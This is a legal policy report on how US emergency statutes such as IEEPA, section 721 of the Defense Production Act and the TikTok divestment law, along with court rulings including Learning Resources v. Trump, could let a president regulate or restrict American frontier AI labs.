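1. An "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy has its source wholly or substantially outside the United States.
2. The president has declared a national emergency about that threat.
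3. The order concerns property in which a foreign country or national has "any interest". A few powers over foreign exchange and the import or export of securities don't require this.

A Chinese operation to steal an American lab's weights would clearly be a foreign threat. Foreign hackers who used the lab's model to attack American hospitals would probably count as one too. But if officials feared that a model might escape its developer's control, the source of the danger would be in the United States. To use the Act, they would have to argue that a substantial part of the threat was foreign, such as the risk that a hostile government would exploit the escape.

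The Act is stricter than the National Emergencies Act about reusing an old emergency. The president may use the powers only against the threat for which he declared the emergency, and a new threat needs a new declaration. In practice, presidents describe threats broadly enough to cover later actions. Trump's August 2020 orders against TikTok and WeChat, for example, relied on an emergency he had declared over foreign technology in May 2019. Presidents declared 69 emergencies under IEEPA between 1977 and January 2024, when 39 were still in force.

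The president must consult Congress "in every possible instance" before using the Act. Once he uses it, he must immediately report to Congress why he considers the threat unusual and extraordinary.

### What an order can do

Section 1702 lets the president investigate, regulate, "direct and compel", nullify or prohibit almost anything that someone might do with the property, including holding, using, transferring or exporting it. So he could forbid a lab from signing a contract with a foreign customer, cancel a contract it had already signed, or make it move the customer's deposit to another account.

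The Act's powers have limits. For example, the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) that the power to regulate imports doesn't include the power to impose tariffs.

Orders under the Act can bind American companies, because it covers any person or property subject to US jurisdiction. The Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control runs most of the sanctions and can license exceptions. The government can also demand sworn reports and business records about foreign interests in property, much as it can demand information under section 705 of the Defense Production Act. The Act protects a company that complies in good faith from lawsuits, so a cloud provider that cut off a sanctioned customer would have a good defence.

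The penalties are much heavier than those for refusing a rated order. The statute sets the maximum civil penalty at $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and the government can impose it even if the violation was unintentional. A lab that sold $50 million of model access to a banned customer could therefore owe $100 million. A wilful violation is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison.

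### Blocking and vesting

The government can use IEEPA to freeze property (blocking) or take ownership of it (vesting). Vesting is much harder to justify:

| | Blocking | Vesting |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The owner keeps title but needs a licence to deal in the property | Title passes to whichever agency or person the president names |
| When it is available | During an emergency under the Act, including while officials investigate | When the United States is in armed hostilities or has suffered a foreign attack |
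| Whose property | Anyone's, if a foreign country or national has an interest in it | A foreign person, organization or country that the president finds took part in the hostilities or attack, or aided them |
| What happens next | The property usually stays frozen, though the president can direct its transfer | The government can use or sell it for the benefit of the United States |

Congress added the vesting power after the attacks of 11 September 2001, at the request of Attorney General John Ashcroft, who said that freezing terrorists' money wasn't enough. Presidents appear to have used the power only once up to January 2024. On 20 March 2003, as the United States invaded Iraq, President George W. Bush took title to the Iraqi government's frozen funds, about $1.9 billion. By March 2004, the American-led authority governing Iraq had spent $1.67 billion of that on needs such as salaries,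 pensions and running ministries.

An American lab isn't a "foreign person", so the president couldn't use the Act to confiscate its model weights, even during a war. He might be able to confiscate a foreign investor's shares in the lab, but only if he found that the investor had helped attack the United States or fight against it.

Blocking can still destroy a company, though the government doesn't become its owner. In a 2012 case about a charity, the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals said that naming an organization as a target freezes all its assets and stops almost everyone from dealing with it. In *IPT Co. v. Department of the Treasury* (1994), a federal court in New York held that blocking a business wasn't a taking of property, even if the business had to close. The owners kept their title and could claim the assets, or the proceeds of any sale, once the government lifted the order.

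### What counts as a foreign interest?

Courts have read "any interest" broadly, but mostly in cases about hostile governments and alleged supporters of terrorism.

The leading case came out of the Iran hostage crisis. Dames & Moore, an American company, had sued Iran for unpaid work and persuaded a court to hold Iranian assets in case it won. In January 1981, as part of a deal to free the hostages, the United States agreed to return Iranian assets and send American companies' claims to an international tribunal. Presidents Carter and Reagan issued orders that cancelled court holds like the one Dames & Moore had obtained, made banks transfer the assets and suspended the claims.

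In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), Justice William Rehnquist wrote for the Supreme Court that IEEPA authorized the president to cancel legal holds on Iranian assets and order the assets transferred. It did not authorize him to suspend claims, because an American company's claim against Iran isn't Iranian property. A lab could use that reasoning to argue that its contract rights don't become foreign property just because the other party is foreign.

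The Court upheld the suspension anyway. Presidents had long settled Americans' claims against other countries, Congress had accepted the practice, and the Court treated related laws as a sign that Congress wanted the president to have broad discretion. A president can therefore sometimes act even where IEEPA doesn't authorize it. The government would struggle to use this argument to take over a frontier lab, because presidents have no comparable history of taking over software companies with Congress's approval.

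Later cases dealt with American organizations. In December 2001, the Treasury froze all the assets of Global Relief Foundation, an Illinois charity that worked in about 25 places abroad. The charity argued that an American corporation's property belongs to the corporation, so no foreigner has an interest in it. In *Global Relief Foundation, Inc. v. O'Neill* (2002), Judge Frank Easterbrook rejected that argument for the Seventh Circuit, reasoning that al-Qaeda could otherwise protect its money by setting up a company in Delaware. Under his reading, a foreign interest depends on who benefits from the assets and how they "could be controlled and used". But he also wrote that a foreign beneficial interest doesn't automatically justify a freeze.

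The D.C. Circuit went slightly further the next year in a case about the Holy Land Foundation, a charity that the Treasury linked to Hamas. According to the Department of Justice's *Holy Land Foundation v. Ashcroft* brief, the court held that the foreign interest need not be legally enforceable. The court considered it enough that Hamas officials had given the charity money and that the charity had raised money for Hamas.

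The government has also lost some cases. In *KindHearts v. Geithner* (2009), a federal judge in Ohio held that freezing an Ohio charity's assets was a seizure under the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches and seizures. The judge thought the Treasury could have obtained a warrant first. According to the Charity & Security Network, which follows such cases for nonprofits, earlier rulings for the government hadn't settled the Fourth Amendment question because they were about whether a freeze was a taking under the Fifth Amendment.

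The Fifth Circuit limited the meaning of "property" in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024). It held that the Treasury couldn't block unchangeable cryptocurrency software that ran on a public network, because nobody could own or control it. A developer of an open-weight model might try to use this case once copies had spread widely. The case would help a lab with secret weights much less, because such a lab makes money by controlling who can use its model.

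### Exceptions for communications and information

Even in an emergency, IEEPA bars the president from regulating some exchanges, "directly or indirectly". The exceptions cover personal communications that transfer nothing of value, most humanitarian donations of goods, ordinary travel, and the import or export of "information or informational materials". Congress added the exception for information in 1988 and broadened it in 1994 to cover any format, including CD-ROMs. In 2020, two federal judges relied on the exceptions for communications and information to stop restrictions on TikTok.

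A lab could argue that a model's weights and answers are both information, but both arguments have problems. The Treasury's rules exclude materials that aren't "fully created and in existence" at the time of the transaction, and in 2011 the Third Circuit upheld that limit in the case of a man who had marketed chemical engineering software to Iranian companies. A chatbot writes its answer after the customer asks, so the answer might not qualify. Weights that a lab has already published would have a better chance.

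The exception also excludes information subject to certain export controls. The statute identifies those controls by citing two sections of an export law that Congress repealed in 2018, and Congress never corrected the reference. A lab could argue that this exclusion no longer applies to anything new, though a court would probably read it as covering the replacement controls.

### A US lab with a Gulf investor

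Suppose an American lab earns $40 billion a year, $12 billion of it from foreign customers. A Gulf state's sovereign wealth fund owns 8% of the lab. The lab employs 2,000 researchers, 400 of them foreign nationals, and rents a quarter of its compute in data centres abroad. The president declares an emergency over foreign access to advanced AI.

The fund's shares are the clearest target. The president could freeze them, stop the fund from voting or selling them, and hold any dividends in a blocked account. He could also bar the fund from investing more, which might hurt the lab more than the freeze. The lab itself could keep operating. Under the Treasury's usual rule, a company is automatically blocked only if blocked persons own at least 50% of it.

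A more aggressive administration might argue that an 8% shareholder has an interest in everything the lab owns, including the weights, because it shares in the profits. The words "any interest" and Easterbrook's focus on who benefits give this argument some support. But a court would probably reject it, because a shareholder normally owns shares in a company, not the company's assets, and a passive fund has no control over how the lab uses its weights. Almost every large American company has foreign shareholders, so the argument would also give the president emergency power over most of the economy, a power Congress tried to take away in 1977.

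The stock options and unpaid wages of an AI lab's foreign researchers are property in which foreign nationals have an interest, so the government could freeze them. It could also ban transactions with particular researchers, which would in practice force the lab to dismiss them. In *Paradissiotis v. United States* (2001), a court refused to compensate a man who had lost stock options because of sanctions. But the government would need to connect the researchers to the declared threat, and those living in the United States could raise constitutional objections. The government also couldn't use the Act to make anyone stay at the lab, because a researcher's future work isn't property.

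The president could easily cut off the lab's overseas compute, which is a quarter of its total. The lab rents those buildings and machines from foreign companies, so the president could ban the payments, cancel the leases or forbid the lab to put weights on the machines. US officials couldn't use the act to physically take over a data centre in another country, but they could punish the American lab for continuing to use it. If the lab couldn't replace the lost compute, a training run that would have taken 90 days on all its chips would take about 120.

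The president could also stop the lab from serving foreign customers, which could cost it up to $12 billion a year in revenue. He would have a stronger legal case for banning service to named companies that threatened national security than for banning service to every foreign user of the chatbot, because the broader ban would conflict with the law's exceptions for communications and information. Neither ban would affect sales to Americans. But if the lab wanted to publish its model weights, an order against giving them to foreigners could also keep Americans from getting them, because anything on the open internet is available abroad.

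The phrase "direct and compel" might allow something closer to a takeover if the lab had built a custom model that the Gulf state owned. The president could perhaps make the lab transfer that model's weights to a federal agency, as he made banks transfer Iranian money. The agency would then hold the Gulf state's property, and the lab would object if the model revealed the lab's secrets. The government still wouldn't get the general model that the lab sells to everyone else.

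The most extreme option would be to block the whole lab, as the Treasury did with the charities. Officials would need evidence that the lab was working for a foreign enemy, and an ordinary commercial relationship with a Gulf state would be far from enough. A blocked lab couldn't pay staff or rent compute without a licence, so the order would effectively shut it down, which would be of little use to an administration that wanted the model for itself.

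Experts disagree somewhat about how useful IEEPA is for governing AI. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* (July 2024) lists it among the more promising existing laws, but concludes that existing laws can't support a full licensing system. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, are more sceptical. They think that using the Act to make American companies submit models for government review would stretch the statute, and that courts would probably not accept it. The Gulf example suggests that they are right about review of a domestic release. The government would have a much better case if it only wanted conditions on foreign sales or foreign compute. A lab that needed those sales might then agree to a review that the president couldn't order.

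### The technology, cloud and investment orders

Presidents have built three programmes on IEEPA that affect AI companies, all of them aimed at foreign ties.

Trump's May 2019 order on information and communications technology lets the Commerce Department ban or restrict deals involving technology from companies linked to "foreign adversaries" such as China and Russia. Biden and then Trump renewed the emergency behind it. In June 2024, Commerce used the order to ban sales of antivirus software by the Russian company Kaspersky. In January 2025, it issued rules against Chinese and Russian software in internet-connected cars, which bind both American and foreign carmakers. Commerce could try to stop a US lab from buying Chinese networking equipment or building a product on a Chinese model. The order gives Commerce no general power over a model that the lab developed itself, and the Gulf fund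 in the example wouldn't count as a foreign adversary.

On 19 January 2021, his last full day in office, Trump ordered Commerce to make American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. He based the order on the 2015 national emergency over cyberattacks. The order also lets Commerce restrict accounts held by people, or located in countries, that it links to malicious cyber activity. In January 2024, Commerce proposed rules that combined these identity checks with the reports on foreign AI training that Biden's 2023 order required. It had not finalized them when Biden left office. Trump then revoked Biden's order but left his own in place, so Commerce could still finalize the identity rules, though it doesn't appear to have done so.

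The third programme restricts American investment abroad. Biden's August 2023 order led to Treasury rules that took effect on 2 January 2025 and cover investments in Chinese companies working on AI, advanced chips and quantum technology. Americans generally can't invest in a Chinese company that develops a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's reporting order. They must notify the Treasury if the model used more than 10²³. The rules also cover new subsidiaries, so a US lab couldn't avoid them by opening a research centre in Shanghai to train such a model.

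Congress has since written this programme into permanent law. The annual defence authorization law of December 2025 added outbound investment restrictions to the Defense Production Act and extended them to more countries and technologies. The Treasury has until March 2027 to write the new rules, and the existing rules apply until the new ones take effect. After that, the government will be able to restrict these investments without a declared emergency.

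## What did the TikTok and WeChat cases decide about presidential power?

In 2020, federal courts stopped President Trump from using IEEPA to ban the Chinese-owned apps TikTok and WeChat. In 2025, the Supreme Court allowed a very similar TikTok ban that Congress had passed into law. The 2020 rulings would help an AI lab that wanted to keep serving foreign customers. The 2025 ruling depended on Chinese control of TikTok, so it is less of a threat to American labs than it may seem.

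### The bans of 2020

On 6 August 2020, Trump signed separate orders against two Chinese-owned apps, ByteDance's video app TikTok and Tencent's messaging and payment app WeChat. Both orders relied on the national emergency he had declared in 2019 over foreign technology. In *Addressing the Threat Posed by TikTok*, Trump (2020) wrote that the app's data could help China track federal employees and blackmail people. He also complained of censorship and disinformation, and those complaints later hurt the government's case.

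The orders left it to the Secretary of Commerce, Wilbur Ross, to decide which transactions to ban. On 18 September he published his lists. American companies could no longer:

- distribute or update the apps through an app store
- host them or carry their internet traffic under contract
- use their code in other software
- process payments through WeChat.

The WeChat bans would start on 20 September. TikTok would leave the app stores a week later and lose its other suppliers on 12 November. Ross didn't forbid anyone to use the apps, but he said WeChat would, for all practical purposes, shut down in the United States. An administration could try to cut off an AI service's suppliers in the same way, since most labs depend on cloud companies.

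### The order to sell TikTok

On 14 August, Trump used a different law, Section 721 of the Defense Production Act, to order ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. Section 721 lets the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal departments chaired by the Treasury, review foreign takeovers of American businesses and some smaller foreign investments. The committee can negotiate security conditions or send the case to the president, who can block a deal or undo it years later. Trump's order concerned ByteDance's 2017 purchase of an app called Musical.ly, which it had merged with TikTok.

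The president doesn't need to declare an emergency to use section 721. He must find credible evidence that the foreign buyer might threaten national security, and he must conclude that other laws, leaving aside IEEPA, don't give him adequate power. Courts can't review these findings, although the D.C. Circuit held in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) that a company must get a chance to see and answer the unclassified evidence. Section 721 has no expiry date, so it would stay in force if the rest of the Act lapsed.

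*Regarding the Acquisition of Musical.ly by ByteDance Ltd* (2020), Trump's order in the Federal Register, gave ByteDance 90 days to sell everything, anywhere in the world, that supported TikTok in the United States. The committee could object to the buyer, and until the sale its officials could inspect TikTok's American premises, copy records, audit software and interview staff. TikTok Inc. was an American company, so the order shows that having a foreign parent can expose an American company to close supervision.

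The main limit on section 721 is that it applies only when there is a foreign investor. In the earlier example, a Gulf state's fund owned 8% of an American lab. If that investment fell within the committee's jurisdiction, the president could make the fund sell its shares, or the committee could let it keep them if the lab accepted security conditions. Neither the president nor the committee could make the lab's American owners sell theirs.

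### How the courts ruled in 2020

WeChat users sued without Tencent. In *U.S. WeChat Users Alliance v. Trump* (2020), Judge Laurel Beeler of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California blocked the WeChat bans on First Amendment grounds on 19 September, the day before they were due to start. WeChat had about 19 million regular users in the United States. Many spoke little English or had family in China, where the government blocks most Western alternatives, and Beeler thought that many such users had no real substitute. One plaintiff, Elaine Peng, used the app to run a mental health charity with more than 400 clients.

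Beeler accepted that China's activities raised serious security concerns, but found "scant little evidence" that banning WeChat for everyone would address them. The government could have barred it from official devices instead. She held only that the users had raised "serious questions", which can be enough for a preliminary injunction in the Ninth Circuit if a ban would hurt the plaintiffs much more than a delay would hurt the government. She wasn't convinced that they would win under IEEPA.

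TikTok's own lawsuit had more success with IEEPA's exceptions for personal communications and information, which bar the president from regulating either, even indirectly. In *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020), Judge Carl Nichols of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia blocked the app-store ban on 27 September, hours before it was due to start. He held that the ban probably violated both exceptions.

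The government argued that it had banned only dealings between businesses. Nichols answered that cutting off TikTok's suppliers was an indirect way to stop people from sharing videos. The government also argued that TikTok's messages weren't protected because they transferred something of value, at least to TikTok. Nichols pointed out that, by that reasoning, the Act wouldn't protect a letter either, because the mail carrier gains from delivering it.

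On 30 October 2020, Judge Wendy Beetlestone of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania blocked all five TikTok bans in *Marland v. Trump* (2020). Three people who made money from their videos had brought the case. Beetlestone relied only on IEEPA's exception for information. The government warned that this would create an "IEEPA-free zone", and she replied that Congress had created one itself. *An "IEEPA-Free Zone" for TikTok and other Chinese Mobile Applications?* (Jeydel and Egan, 2021) describes such a zone as a shield against sanctions and other trade restrictions.

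Nichols also blocked all the TikTok bans on 7 December, in a second opinion in *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020). He again relied on both exceptions, and added that Commerce had acted arbitrarily by ignoring an obvious alternative, which was to make the bans depend on whether ByteDance sold TikTok. Commerce had written in its own memo that TikTok was an unmanageable risk "barring a complete divestiture", yet the government conceded that the bans would have started on 12 November even if a sale had gone through.

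This second ground could matter to AI companies because it would apply even if an order had nothing to do with information. Courts can't review the president's own actions for arbitrariness under the Administrative Procedure Act, but they can review those of the department that carries out his order. A department that cut off a lab's foreign customers without considering an alternative such as identity checks could be challenged on the same ground.

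### Does the aim or the effect of an order matter?

Beetlestone and Nichols disagreed about what it means to regulate information indirectly. Beetlestone looked at the effect of the bans, which would stop over 100 million Americans from exchanging videos with about 600 million users abroad. She didn't think it mattered whether the government had intended that effect.

In his December opinion, Nichols concluded from the government's stated goals that the bans were partly aimed at information. Trump and Commerce had said they wanted to stop Chinese propaganda and keep user data from China, and Commerce had counted text, images, video and audio as data. Nichols wrote that if the government shut down the New York Times for smuggling drugs, it might not be regulating news at all, but it would be if its goal were to keep out Russian propaganda, even if it only stopped suppliers from selling ink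 to the newspaper.

Suppose the president orders cloud companies to stop serving an American lab's model to foreigners because hackers are using it to attack hospitals. The government could argue under Nichols's test that it was targeting the attacks and that any loss of information was incidental. The lab could win under Beetlestone's test by showing that the order stopped millions of people abroad from getting the model's answers. An administration that had learned from the 2020 cases would not complain about the model's political opinions in its order.

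### What the injunctions settled

All four rulings granted preliminary injunctions, which keep things as they are while a case continues. A judge normally asks whether the plaintiffs will probably win, whether they would otherwise suffer harm that the court can't repair later, and whether an injunction is fair and in the public interest. The judge often decides on a limited record and can reach a different conclusion after a full hearing. District court rulings also don't bind other judges, so these cases are useful precedents but don't settle the law.

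The government appealed, but no appeals court decided whether the bans were lawful. In February 2021, the new Biden administration asked to pause the cases, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. In June, Biden revoked the orders against the two apps and replaced them with general criteria for reviewing foreign software. The government then dropped its appeals.

The order to sell TikTok stayed in place, but nobody enforced it. ByteDance had challenged it in the D.C. Circuit, which paused the case so the two sides could negotiate. They spent 2021 and 2022 working on a security agreement, but officials eventually decided ByteDance's proposal wasn't good enough.

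### How Congress changed the law

In April 2024, Congress passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act. It forbids companies to distribute, maintain or update an app in the United States while a foreign adversary controls it. The ban is much like the one Ross had tried to impose, but it didn't depend on IEEPA, so IEEPA's exceptions didn't apply.

The Act named TikTok and ByteDance and gave them 270 days, until 19 January 2025, to complete a sale that ended Chinese control. The president could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if he certified to Congress that there was progress towards a sale. After public notice and a report, he can also designate other apps that are controlled by a foreign adversary and pose a significant threat. This power covers companies whose apps have more than a million monthly users and let them create, share and view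 content. A Chinese chatbot might qualify if it had enough sharing features, but an American-controlled one wouldn't.

TikTok and a group of its users argued that the Act violated the First Amendment. The D.C. Circuit assumed that the Act had to pass strict scrutiny, the hardest test for the government to meet, and upheld it. The Supreme Court also upheld it, but under an easier test.

In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*, decided without dissent on 17 January 2025, the U.S. Supreme Court assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied. It held that the Act was subject to no more than intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to serve an important government aim unrelated to suppressing speech and not to burden substantially more speech than necessary.

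The Court upheld the Act because the government wanted to keep China from collecting data on 170 million Americans, regardless of what they said on TikTok. The Court deferred to Congress's prediction that China might demand the data, even without proof that it had done so, and noted that TikTok could keep operating if ByteDance sold it. TikTok argued that the government also wanted to stop China from secretly manipulating what users saw, which is a concern about content. The Court didn't decide whether that aim was acceptable, because it thought Congress would have passed the Act just to prevent the data collection.

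In 2020, the same concern about data had weakened the government's case before Nichols, because IEEPA forbids the president to restrict the flow of information across borders. Under the First Amendment, the concern helped the government because it didn't depend on what anyone was saying. IEEPA's exceptions can therefore protect a company when the Constitution might not, but Congress can remove that protection by passing another law.

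The Court ruled only a week after hearing the case. It stressed the "inherent narrowness" of its ruling and wrote that a law aimed at any other speaker would need separate analysis. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but had serious reservations about calling the Act content neutral. He was also glad that the Court hadn't relied on classified evidence that TikTok couldn't see.

### Why the ban didn't last

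President Biden said he wouldn't enforce the deadline, which fell on his last full day in office (Fitzhenry, *Supreme Court Rebuffs Free Speech Defense in Upholding TikTok Divestment*, 2025). TikTok went dark anyway but soon came back (Wiggin and Dana, *Supreme Court Update*, 2025). On 20 January, Trump told the Attorney General not to enforce the Act for 75 days. He extended this pause several times during 2025, although the Act allowed only one extension and he hadn't made the certifications it required.

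TikTok's suppliers took a large risk by relying on President Trump. The Act lets the government seek up to $5,000 for each user whom a company helps to reach a banned app, or up to $850 billion for 170 million users. Attorney General Pam Bondi wrote to Apple, Google and other companies, assuring them that they had broken no law and that the government was giving up any claims against them. No court appears to have decided whether she could give up those claims.

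In September 2025, Trump approved a plan for a new American-controlled company to run TikTok in the United States, and the deal closed on 22 January 2026. Oracle, Silver Lake (an investment firm) and MGX (an Abu Dhabi investment company) each took 15%. ByteDance kept 19.9%, just below the 20% at which the Act treats an app as foreign-controlled. ByteDance also licensed its recommendation algorithm to the new company. Critics doubt that the license is lawful, because the Act forbids the two companies to cooperate in running the algorithm. But under the Act, the president determines whether a sale qualifies.

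For a year, TikTok's business depended on the president's willingness to ignore a law the Supreme Court had upheld. If Congress passed an equally severe law about AI, a president could use it to bargain with labs without ever enforcing it.

### Would the 2020 rulings protect AI models?

No court has applied the TikTok rulings to an AI model, but *Marland* is relevant to the Treasury's exclusion of materials that don't yet exist. In that case, Judge Beetlestone read the Third Circuit's 2011 ruling on the exclusion to mean that IEEPA lets the president restrict materials made to suit a particular buyer, but not mass-produced ones.

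Beetlestone declined to consider whether each TikTok video existed before its creator opened the app. She asked whether the bans threatened the wide exchange of information. A lab with hundreds of millions of users could argue that a ban on its chatbot would threaten that exchange, even though the chatbot's answers look custom-made. The lab would have a much weaker case for a model it had adapted for one foreign client.

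Weights are easier to defend as a mass-produced item, at least if the lab publishes them and everyone downloads the same file. But they don't much resemble the films, photographs and news feeds that the Act lists, since people watch or read those and a computer runs the weights. The lab could answer that the list is only a set of examples and includes CD-ROMs, which often held software. That argument seems reasonable for published weights, but less so for a secret copy that a lab sends to a foreign government.

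The exception for personal communications probably wouldn't help an AI lab. Nichols held that a message loses protection only if the people communicating transfer something of value between themselves, and that what the platform gains doesn't count as such a transfer. But a chatbot user isn't writing to another person, and a paying subscriber transfers value to the lab that supplies the answers.

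The government might also call model access a service. In litigation over Trump's 2025 sanctions concerning the International Criminal Court (ICC), the government said its order couldn't stop the transmission of information. The ACLU (2025), a civil liberties group, replied that the order still banned speech that provided a service to the ICC's prosecutor. A lab would face the same difficulty if officials said they were restricting paid technical help and not what the model wrote.

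### Could an AI company's users sue?

Users directly harmed by a ban on an AI model could sue, as the WeChat users and TikTok creators did. Their lawsuits can matter a lot when a company would rather negotiate with the government than fight it. Users can also tell the court about harms that the company doesn't suffer, such as losing touch with relatives.

But an AI customer might find it harder to win. Beeler relied on the lack of any substitute for WeChat, whereas someone who loses access to one lab's model can usually switch to another. Also, the IEEPA exception for information covers only imports and exports, and an American who sends questions to a server in Virginia isn't importing anything. The best plaintiff might therefore be a researcher who uses the model with colleagues abroad.

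A win for one user might not protect the rest, either. Both Beeler and Beetlestone issued nationwide injunctions, but in *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that judges probably can't give broader relief than the plaintiffs need. Beetlestone's reasoning might still justify broad relief under that rule. App stores and hosting companies support the whole app, so she saw no workable way to keep it running only for the three creators who sued and their followers. But cloud companies can cut off individual AI customers much more easily, so a judge today might restore access only for the people who sued.

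### Why American ownership matters

The government's 2025 win against TikTok would be hard to use as precedent against an American-owned lab. The Supreme Court repeatedly relied on China's power to make ByteDance hand over data, and it noted that foreign organizations have no First Amendment rights for what they do abroad. An American lab has those rights, and no foreign government can order it to hand over its users' conversations in the same way. The two laws the government used to demand a sale, section 721 and the 2024 Act, don't apply to a company without the required foreign ties.

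The 2020 rulings apply better to American AI companies, because IEEPA's exceptions don't depend on who owns the company. If a president can't use IEEPA to cut off a Chinese-owned app that he considers a spying risk, stopping an American lab from sending similar information abroad should be at least as hard. But the exceptions limit only IEEPA, so a president who wanted to keep a model from foreigners could use export controls instead.

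Congress could also require American labs to guard their model weights against theft. The government could defend that law as content neutral and ask judges to defer to Congress's predictions about the danger, as the Supreme Court did in the TikTok case. A law that banned a model because of its answers would probably face strict scrutiny.

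## How far did the second Trump administration extend emergency statutes, and what did courts allow?

Since January 2025, President Trump has used emergency statutes in ways no earlier president had tried, above all to tax imports from almost every country. Courts rejected those tariffs and an order that kept a Michigan coal plant open, but only long after the orders took effect. The government kept collecting the tariffs for almost nine months after a court first ruled against them. None of these orders targeted a frontier lab, but they are good evidence of how long an administration can keep a doubtful order in force.

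### How many emergencies has Trump declared?

Trump declared eight national emergencies in his first 100 days back in office, more than any other modern president in that time, according to NPR Illinois (2025). Presidents had averaged about seven per four-year term since 1981, according to a New York Times analysis reprinted in The Spokesman-Review.

By August 2025, Trump had declared nine or ten emergencies in his second term. beSpacific's *How Trump Used 10 Emergency Declarations to Justify Hundreds of Actions* gives the higher figure, which may include the crime emergency he declared in Washington, D.C., under a different law. He declared at least three more in 2026, over Venezuela's oil revenue, Cuba and the security of the electricity grid. That makes at least 12 in less than two years, nearly four times the earlier average rate.

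The contrast with recent presidents is smaller. The Washington Examiner's *Trump utilizes national emergency declarations to deploy agenda* reports 11 declarations by Biden and 13 by Trump in his first term. Obama made 12 and George W. Bush made 14, each over eight years.

The bigger change is that Trump uses emergencies for more than sanctions on foreigners, which is mostly what earlier presidents used them for. According to a count published by Lawfare, he was on pace to issue more emergency orders that don't rely on IEEPA than every administration since 2000 combined. These orders matter more to an American company, because many of the laws behind them don't require a foreign interest.

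### The tariffs

IEEPA lets the president "regulate" imports of foreign property to deal with a foreign threat. In early 2025 Trump cited illegal drugs as such a threat, declared an emergency, and put tariffs of 25% on most Canadian and Mexican goods and 10% on most Chinese goods. On 2 April he declared another emergency over the trade deficit and put tariffs of at least 10% on imports from all trading partners, with higher rates for dozens of them. He then changed the rates often. Within about a week, the trade-deficit tariff on Chinese goods went from 34% to 84% to 125%.

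Five small businesses and 12 states sued over the tariffs in the Court of International Trade, a specialized federal court. Two other small businesses, including the toy company Learning Resources, sued in a federal district court in Washington. Both courts ruled against the tariffs in late May 2025. Lower courts put both rulings on hold until the Supreme Court could decide (Congressional Research Service, 2026). In August the Federal Circuit Court of Appeals agreed with the trade court by seven votes to four, but the government kept collecting the tariffs.

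#### What the Supreme Court decided

On 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorize the president to impose tariffs.

Chief Justice Roberts started from the Constitution, which gives Congress the power to tax. A tariff is a tax on imports, and the government conceded that the president has no power of his own to impose one in peacetime. So everything depended on the word "regulate", which is one of nine verbs in the relevant part of IEEPA. Roberts gave several reasons why it doesn't cover tariffs:

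- When Congress lets a president impose tariffs, it says so clearly and sets limits. IEEPA doesn't mention tariffs or duties at all.
- The government couldn't name any other statute in which a power to regulate includes a power to tax. The Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, regulates share trading but can't tax it.
- IEEPA also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids the government to tax. If "regulate" included taxing, part of the Act would be unconstitutional.
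- No president had found a tariff power in the Act in almost fifty years.

The government also argued that a president who can ban imports must be able to do something milder, such as taxing them. Roberts answered that taxing imports is a different kind of power, not a milder form of banning them, because it raises revenue.

All six justices in the majority accepted this reading of the text. Only Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett also relied on the major questions doctrine. Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought ordinary statutory interpretation was enough. Jackson would also have consulted the committee reports that Congress wrote when it passed the Act.

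Brett Kavanaugh dissented, joined by Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito. His best historical argument was that a court had upheld President Nixon's 10% tariff of 1971 under the same words in the Trading with the Enemy Act. Congress copied those words into IEEPA two years after that ruling. Kavanaugh also thought it odd that a president could now block every import from China but not impose a one-dollar tariff. Thomas wrote separately that Congress may give the president most of its powers over foreign trade.

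The majority's distinction between bans and taxes seems sensible. A ban raises no money, so a president has less reason to keep it longer than he needs to. Kavanaugh's point about China still has some force as policy, since the distinction leaves the president with the power to ban imports, which can hurt importers more than a tax.

#### What the ruling left alone

The Court declined to define the limits of the power to regulate imports. It didn't question the power to freeze assets or ban transactions, and it didn't decide whether the trade deficit was a real emergency. Roberts described the Act's verbs as covering actions for "controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce", which government lawyers would quote to defend a ban on an AI lab's foreign sales.

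A lab could use other parts of the opinion. Roberts gave each verb a distinct meaning and refused to read a large power into a general word. That would help a lab if the president claimed that "regulate" or "direct and compel" let him take ownership of its weights, because Congress wrote a separate vesting power with strict conditions. Roberts also called *Dames & Moore*, the 1981 case about Iranian assets, "exceedingly narrow", which makes it harder for the government to use that case to fill gaps in the statute.

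The major questions doctrine may help a lab less than it appears to. Kavanaugh counted six justices who would not apply it to foreign affairs: the three dissenters and the three who don't recognize the doctrine at all. A lab that challenged an IEEPA order would probably have to win on the statute's wording. The doctrine might help more against an order under the Defense Production Act, because all three dissenters have applied it in domestic cases. But the government would argue that a military order for AI concerns national security, which Kavanaugh would also exempt.

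#### What the administration did next

On the day of the ruling, Trump announced a 10% tariff on most imports under section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974. Skadden's *US Trade Court Strikes Down Section 122 Tariffs* (2026) explains that this section allows a surcharge of up to 15% for no more than 150 days to deal with serious international payments problems.

In May a majority of the trade court held that this tariff was unlawful too. Cooley's *Trade Court Rejects Section 122 Tariffs, Appeal Pending* (2026) reports that the court refused to block the tariff for everyone. The Federal Circuit then paused the narrower relief that the trade court had granted. On 11 June the appeals court let collection continue during the appeal, according to ABC News' *Appeals court says U.S. government can keep collecting 10% tariffs for now* (2026). The tariff therefore lasted its full 150 days.

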